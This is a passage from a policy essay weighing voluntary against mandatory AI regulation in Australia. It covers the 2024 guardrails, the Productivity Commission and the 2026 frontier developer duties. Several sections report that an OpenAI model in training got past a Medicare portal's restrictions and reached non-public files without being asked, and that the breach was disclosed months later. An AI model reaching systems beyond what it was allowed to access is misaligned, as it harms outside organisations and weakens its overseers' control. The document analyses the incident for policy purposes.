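2. A government can update guidance faster than legislation.
3. Binding rules burden small companies more than large ones.
4. Customers reward companies that follow good practice.

If all four are true, a government should publish guidance, enforce the laws it already has, and legislate only where someone has shown a gap.

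The first premise fits NewCo's chatbot fairly well, since consumer law applies if the chatbot invents a returns policy. But most general laws work only after harm has happened, and only if someone notices it, can prove it and thinks a claim is worth the trouble. Jake Moffatt went to a tribunal for about 800 Canadian dollars, but many people would not have pursued a claim that small. If the chatbot offers a woman a 5 per cent discount and a man 10 per cent, she doesn't know about his offer, so she will probably never use her right to make a claim.

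A supporter of voluntary standards can reply that regulators may act without a complaint, and that a weakness in discrimination law is a reason to amend that law. This is a good reply for companies that use AI, but a weaker one for companies that build it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the paper that proposed mandatory guardrails, noted that Australia had few rules on developing AI, although it did regulate the development of gene and nuclear technology.

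Australia's record on speed supports the second premise. The government replaced its voluntary standard after 13 months, while the mandatory guardrails spent 15 months as a proposal without reaching parliament. But officials can also weaken a voluntary standard quickly, as the National AI Centre did when it dropped the rule on who should lead an audit. Parliament can also put the main duties in an act and let a regulator update the details. And guidance changes quickly only if someone updates it. The errors in the centre's crosswalk were still there nine months later.

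The third premise rests partly on arithmetic. If a compulsory assessment cost $35,000 per system, it would take 1 per cent of NewCo's annual turnover of $3.5 million, but only 0.001 per cent of the turnover of a retailer a thousand times larger. But a law can exempt small companies or low-risk uses. The department proposed something similar in 2024, when it gave parcel delivery as an example of a low-risk use that should be free to flourish.

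A less obvious objection is that voluntary standards also burden small companies. NewCo has to ask its software vendor for test results, understand them and argue when they don't arrive. If the law made the vendor test its product and share the results, NewCo would have less to do. The vendor would pass on some of its costs in the price, but it would spread them over all its customers.

The fourth premise holds only if customers can tell good practice from good marketing. A bank with its own engineers may be able to, but someone asking about a parcel can't. The same department also used trust to argue for regulation, writing that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that it expected regulation to raise that trust. If voluntary good practice reliably earned trust, careful companies should already have had it.

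### The case for binding rules

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Much of the harm falls on people outside the companies that cause it.
2. Companies that take care lose business to those that don't.
3. Outsiders can't check what a company claims about its safety work.
4. Companies don't report incidents unless they have to.

If these are true, the companies that most need a voluntary standard are the least likely to follow it, and nobody outside those companies will find out when they don't.

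To illustrate the first premise, suppose the vendor of NewCo's hiring tool could run a $5,000 bias test that would save rejected applicants $50,000 in lost wages. If only a twentieth of that loss leads to compensation, the vendor can expect to pay $2,500. It therefore saves money by skipping the test, although the vendor and applicants together are $45,000 worse off.

The best objection is that the government should make it easier to sue. If the vendor had to pay the whole $50,000, it would run the test without anyone ordering it to, and it could choose a cheaper method if it knew of one. Liability works well when the victim can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. An applicant who never learns why she was rejected can't trace the harm, and a company whose model helped shut down a power grid probably couldn't pay for the damage.

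The second premise depends on how visible safety work is. If careful testing adds $500 to the price of a $10,000 licence, a careless vendor can undercut a careful one, and buyers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper tool. Critics can answer, correctly in some cases, that testing pays for itself because a tool that rejects good applicants is a bad product, and that large companies may welcome binding rules that a smaller rival can't afford. Still, several frontier developers have made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, so they evidently think care can put them at a disadvantage.

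Companies can already pay for outside audits of their claims, and buyers can require them by contract. But a company that pays for a voluntary audit can choose the auditor, limit the questions and keep the result private. A law can give a regulator the power to prevent all three, though it does not guarantee better checking, since a small regulator may read a well-written report and learn little.

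Compulsory reporting, the remedy for the fourth problem, can also backfire. A company that has to report every problem it finds has a reason not to look hard for them. It may also send the regulator hundreds of trivial reports to be safe. Aviation authorities deal with this by requiring reports of accidents and letting crews report mistakes confidentially. An AI law would probably need something similar, and a duty to monitor.

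### Three systems compared

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters tend to have different systems in mind. The table compares NewCo's chatbot, its hiring tool and a frontier model still in training.

| | Chatbot for parcel questions | Hiring tool | Frontier model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most from a failure? | NewCo and its customers | Applicants | Possibly strangers in another country |
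| Will they notice? | Usually | Rarely | Perhaps only if the developer tells them |
| Can they get compensation? | Often, if the amount is worth a claim | Only if they can prove why the tool rejected them | Hard to say, especially across borders |
| Can an outsider test the system? | Yes, by chatting with it | Partly, with paired CVs | Only if the developer gives access |

Voluntary standards suit the chatbot well, except for hidden faults such as unequal discounts. They suit the hiring tool much less. They suit the frontier model least, because they work by giving the developer's customers and the public something to demand, and a model in training has no customers.

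The severity of the possible harm also matters. A bad chatbot costs a shop some refunds, and the shop can improve it the next week. If a single failure could do irreparable damage, waiting for evidence of a gap before legislating means letting that damage happen first.

### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

The Australian government began by accepting much of the case for binding rules. Its interim response of January 2024 reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. By September the department had concluded from its consultations that the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It also described an "overwhelming view" in submissions that voluntary compliance with Australia's AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. Those submissions responded to the 2023 discussion paper, before the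 ten voluntary guardrails existed, and the people who wrote them are not a representative sample of the public. The submissions are stronger evidence against relying on a page of principles than against relying on a detailed standard.

The September proposal would have applied ten guardrails to developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings. The department asked for comments on how to define those settings, and on whether general-purpose models should count. Nine guardrails were close to the voluntary ones. The tenth, conformity assessment, would have mattered most to companies that already followed the standard, because they would have had to show that they did. Its effect would have depended on who did the assessment, because a company that assesses itself can give the same optimistic answers that it gives in a survey.

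The department described three ways to put the guardrails into law:

| Option | What parliament would do | What it could mean for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain by domain | Add the guardrails to existing regulatory frameworks | New duties in employment or discrimination law |
| 2. Framework | Pass one framework act and amend existing laws to fit it | The same duties, with shared definitions, under existing regulators |
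| 3. Whole economy | Pass a new AI act | Duties under the AI act itself |

The first option keeps the work with regulators who know their subject. A medical regulator, for example, is better placed than a general AI office to judge a diagnostic tool. But the same hiring product might face slightly different rules under each law, and a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one domain. The third option would cover such a model most easily, but could give companies two regulators for one product. The second is meant to avoid both problems, but it requires parliament to amend several acts at once.

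The department preferred rules that take effect before people encounter a system, and wanted them to match other countries' laws where possible. It said this would mean fewer conflicting rules for exporters and would keep countries from competing for investment by lowering their safety requirements. The consultation was open for only four weeks, until 4 October 2024, according to the ministerial release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024).

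### The Productivity Commission and the National AI Plan

The best-known advice against the proposal came from the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser. Its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. The commission preferred to fill any gaps with rules that apply to any technology. It would have used AI-specific rules such as the guardrails only as a last resort, for harms that neither existing law nor those broader rules could address. It also estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and it did not want heavy regulation to delay that gain.

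This adds a sensible procedure to the first premise for voluntary standards. If NewCo treats women unfairly when it sets discounts, they suffer the same wrong whether a manager or a chatbot made the choice, so one law for both is simpler and harder to evade. The weakness is in finding the gaps in the law. A review of existing law can show that no act covers a certain kind of harm, but officials need incident reports to know how often that harm happens. Many companies had no duty to report incidents, which can keep other gaps hidden.

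The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted the commission's position, pausing the guardrails and relying on existing law. In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed reviews already under way, one each on AI in health care, software used as a medical device, and copyright law. The government had ruled out a copyright exception letting developers mine Australian texts and data without permission.

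These reviews suit deployers and makers of specialised products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool already has a regulator, a safety record to compare it with and patients who may complain. None of the three reviews deals with companies training general-purpose models, the part of the supply chain where the department had found few rules a year earlier. The government could have filled this gap without adopting the 2024 guardrails, by keeping the pause for deployers and introducing a short reporting law for developers.

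### The promise of mandatory standards

Talk of mandatory rules had returned by the middle of 2026. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese promised Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Most of them concerned large data centres. He said the government would not try to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk" because that might drive investment away.

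The prime minister argued that a country can set terms before AI companies build, because they need land, energy and computing power, but will struggle to renegotiate afterwards. He compared this with social media, which governments had tried to restrict only once it was widespread. The argument is convincing for data centres, which can't move. But Australia has no such bargaining power over a developer that builds its data centres elsewhere and reaches Australians through the internet.

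Safety was a small part of the plan at this stage. Albanese and colleagues included it among the requirements that the standards would make simpler to check, and left consumer safety to a separate statement. An OpenAI model had broken into a government website four weeks before Albanese gave his speech, and the company had not yet told his government when he spoke.

### The Medicare portal

The federal agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, through an online portal. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got past the portal's restrictions and reached non-public files, according to the government's account, reported by EconoTimes. The prime minister said the model had obtained no personal details. The data consisted of totals, which the government has since published.

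The model was still in training, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI told the government in September, about three months after the breach, in an email to a generic public inbox. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026).

This breach was minor by the usual measures, since nobody's medical history leaked and the portal kept working. It matters because the model did something apparently nobody had asked for, and it affected an organisation that had no connection to the model's training and had to wait for the developer to tell it. The breach is good evidence for the first of the four premises for binding rules (harm to outsiders) and the last (incidents that go unreported).

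One case can't show how often companies stay silent. The three months also run from the breach rather than from the day OpenAI discovered it, so they may include time when the company didn't know about it. A company that stays silent about a known breach needs a disclosure deadline, but a deadline alone won't help a company that hasn't noticed the breach and needs better monitoring.

The government made mistakes as well. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that incident procedures worked for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed for a case like this. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider its policy implications. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that showed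 delays in Canberra after the notification. A law that makes companies report within days is of limited use if the government is slow to act on the reports.

### Did the 2025 guidance already cover it?

The *Guidance for AI Adoption* calls on organisations to track, document and report serious incidents (practice 3.4.1), and it is meant for general-purpose developers as well as shops. OpenAI could have followed this practice in June if it had known about the breach. But the wording is so loose that it is difficult to say when OpenAI would have failed to follow it.

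| | Practice 3.4.1 | The Medicare breach | What a binding rule would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents, with no definition | A company could call it minor because the data contained no personal details | A definition that includes unauthorised access, whatever the data |
| Whom to tell | "Relevant regulators and/or the public" | Services Australia was the victim, not a regulator | A named office, and the organisation affected |
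| When | Within a reasonable time | About three months after the event | A number of days from discovery |
| If the company doesn't | Nothing | Public criticism and two inquiries | A penalty |

The second row is the most surprising. A developer could report such an incident to a regulator and satisfy practice 3.4.1 without telling the organisation whose website its model had entered. Practice 3.4.4, on coordinating responses, doesn't clearly cover this case, because it concerns developers and deployers, and Services Australia was neither.

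Under this practice, companies don't have to report near misses. If the portal had blocked the model's last attempt, OpenAI could have followed the guidance without reporting the incident, even though it would have been just as useful a warning.

The problem was the guidance's loose wording as well as its voluntary status. Even if parliament had copied practice 3.4.1 into an act word for word, OpenAI's lawyers would have had several reasonable defences. The EU's code for general-purpose models sets deadlines in days, which shows that a firmer text is possible.

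### Eighteen recommendations

PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", though it called the company's later engagement constructive. The third of PM&C's 18 recommendations is the most relevant to the voluntary approach. It asks the government to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", where a model acts against its developer's intentions, even if the model doesn't break into any system.

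Two others are that the government should build closer relations with frontier developers by exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do research and training in Australia, partly to gain more influence over them. PM&C's reasons were that developers know the most about their models and that Australia's approach to cybersecurity already relies on cooperation with industry. It also wrote that companies have market incentives to build more capable systems quickly and that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, which is close to the second premise of the argument for binding rules.

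Cooperation and enforcement can support each other, since a company that expects to be fined for staying silent has more reason to talk to the government. They can also conflict. A government that hopes a developer will build a large data centre in Australia may hesitate to fine it, and an official on secondment to the company may hope to work there later. The National AI Centre, which also promotes AI, has the same conflict on a smaller scale. A separate regulator would reduce this conflict.

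The review also covered criminal law. According to EconoTimes, one possibility is a failure-to-prevent offence, which would suit a case like this. Computer crimes generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter the portal. Under such an offence, prosecutors could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model. They would still need to establish which steps are reasonable, and courts might well look to voluntary standards to decide.

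The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, as Xinhua reported. On a reporting law, the advice was only to "consider" one, so the government has not committed to passing it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review creates no new duty.

In October a parliamentary committee with members from both major parties urged the Australian government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early as a condition of training in Australia. Experts inside a company might notice problems that it had missed or played down, and that a reporting duty alone can't reveal. The experts would need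 protection from dismissal and a right to report directly to the government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. He also described new monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI's support weakens the objection that reporting rules are too burdensome for developers. It may also reflect OpenAI's own position, since the company has already had to admit an incident and loses little if its competitors must admit theirs.

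### The announcement of 10 November

On the same day, the government announced its six duties for frontier developers. These go further than the recommendation on reporting because they include independent evaluation and security controls. The new regulator could impose penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute.

None of this is law yet, although the title *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) suggests otherwise. The government has not published the size of the penalties or an estimate of the cost to companies, and it plans more consultation.

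In June, a duty to maintain security controls during training might have stopped the model from reaching the portal. A notification deadline would probably have shortened the delay, provided OpenAI had discovered the breach. Independent evaluation is less certain to have helped, because evaluators usually test a model at chosen moments, and this one misbehaved while doing an ordinary research task. A duty to publish a safety framework would have made little difference, since OpenAI already had one.

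The government's decision to shelve the 2024 guardrails did not necessarily cause the problem. The guardrails were mainly meant to make AI safe before people use it or are subject to its decisions, and this model had not reached that stage. Nine of the ten guardrails also closely followed the voluntary standard, which had no general practice on reporting serious incidents to a regulator. Companies could have met all nine and still told the government nothing until September. The 2026 plan is narrower than the 2024 proposal but fits this case better.

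How well a law works will depend partly on which companies it covers. The group with the most advanced models changes every few months, and a slightly older model can still break into a website, especially if its developer has weaker controls than OpenAI. A duty to report unauthorised access could apply to every developer with little burden, since it would require action only from those with something to report.

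The second is geography. The duties are for companies operating in Australia, and OpenAI sells its products there, so the regulator could threaten those sales. It would have much less power over a foreign developer with no Australian customers, even though that developer's model could enter the same portal. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain, for instance by attracting the computing power for training. That would give Australia more influence over the companies that come, but it would also make the government more dependent on them.

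The case for some binding rules on frontier developers now looks stronger than the case for relying on guidance. The incident happened to a stranger who couldn't have discovered the cause alone, and voluntary reporting was not prompt. The case is strongest for requiring reporting and access for independent evaluators. It is weaker for detailed rules on how to train a model safely, because regulators know less than the companies and could easily require the wrong thing.

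### What stays voluntary for deployers

For NewCo, nearly everything stays voluntary. No general AI law will make it appoint an accountable manager, keep a register, test its chatbot before launch or tell anyone when the chatbot fails. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, NewCo may have duties under product safety or other laws, but the new regulator's rules would not apply.

Some general laws are changing around it, including the privacy rules on automated decisions. In July Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out further plans:

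- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance
- a second round of privacy reform
- possible changes to consumer law on surveillance pricing and on AI agents that buy and sell
- work on AI safety with employers and unions
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

The third item could matter to NewCo. Surveillance pricing means using information about customers to decide what each one pays. A chatbot that gives men larger discounts does something similar, even if nobody planned it. A consumer rule on this would be a good test of the Productivity Commission's approach, since it could cover a chatbot, a spreadsheet and a salesperson in the same way. So far, the ministers have only promised to examine options.

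None of these plans fully covers the hiring tool. The framework for automated decisions applies to federal agencies, so a private employer could ignore it. The frontier duties might apply to the company that trained the underlying model, but not to the vendor or to NewCo. Discrimination law applies to the tool and the people who use it, yet a rejected applicant can't see how the tool ranked anyone else. The work with employers and unions is not a rule, though it may lead to something better.

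The largest weakness in the government's current division between voluntary standards and law is that it depends on who developed the model rather than how it is used. The 2024 proposal would have set legal requirements for high-risk uses, wherever the model came from. The 2026 plan would set them for advanced developers instead, so a biased hiring tool built on an ordinary model stays under voluntary standards even if it affects thousands of job applicants. Starting with frontier models makes sense because they can do damage on a larger scale, but that doesn't justify leaving out high-risk uses of other models.

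A law for hiring tools could be short. The vendor would have to test each version for bias and give employers the results. The employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and have a person reconsider a rejection on request. For a company with 80 applicants, the employer's duties would mean adding a sentence to the job advertisement and spending a few hours rereading applications. The vendor would pay most of the cost of complying with the law.

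The parliamentary committee's final report in November may influence the government, but early accounts don't suggest it will push in this direction. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* described conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, reserved computing capacity for domestic users, and national standards for data centres. Dynamic Business called the mention of small businesses "specific, if brief".
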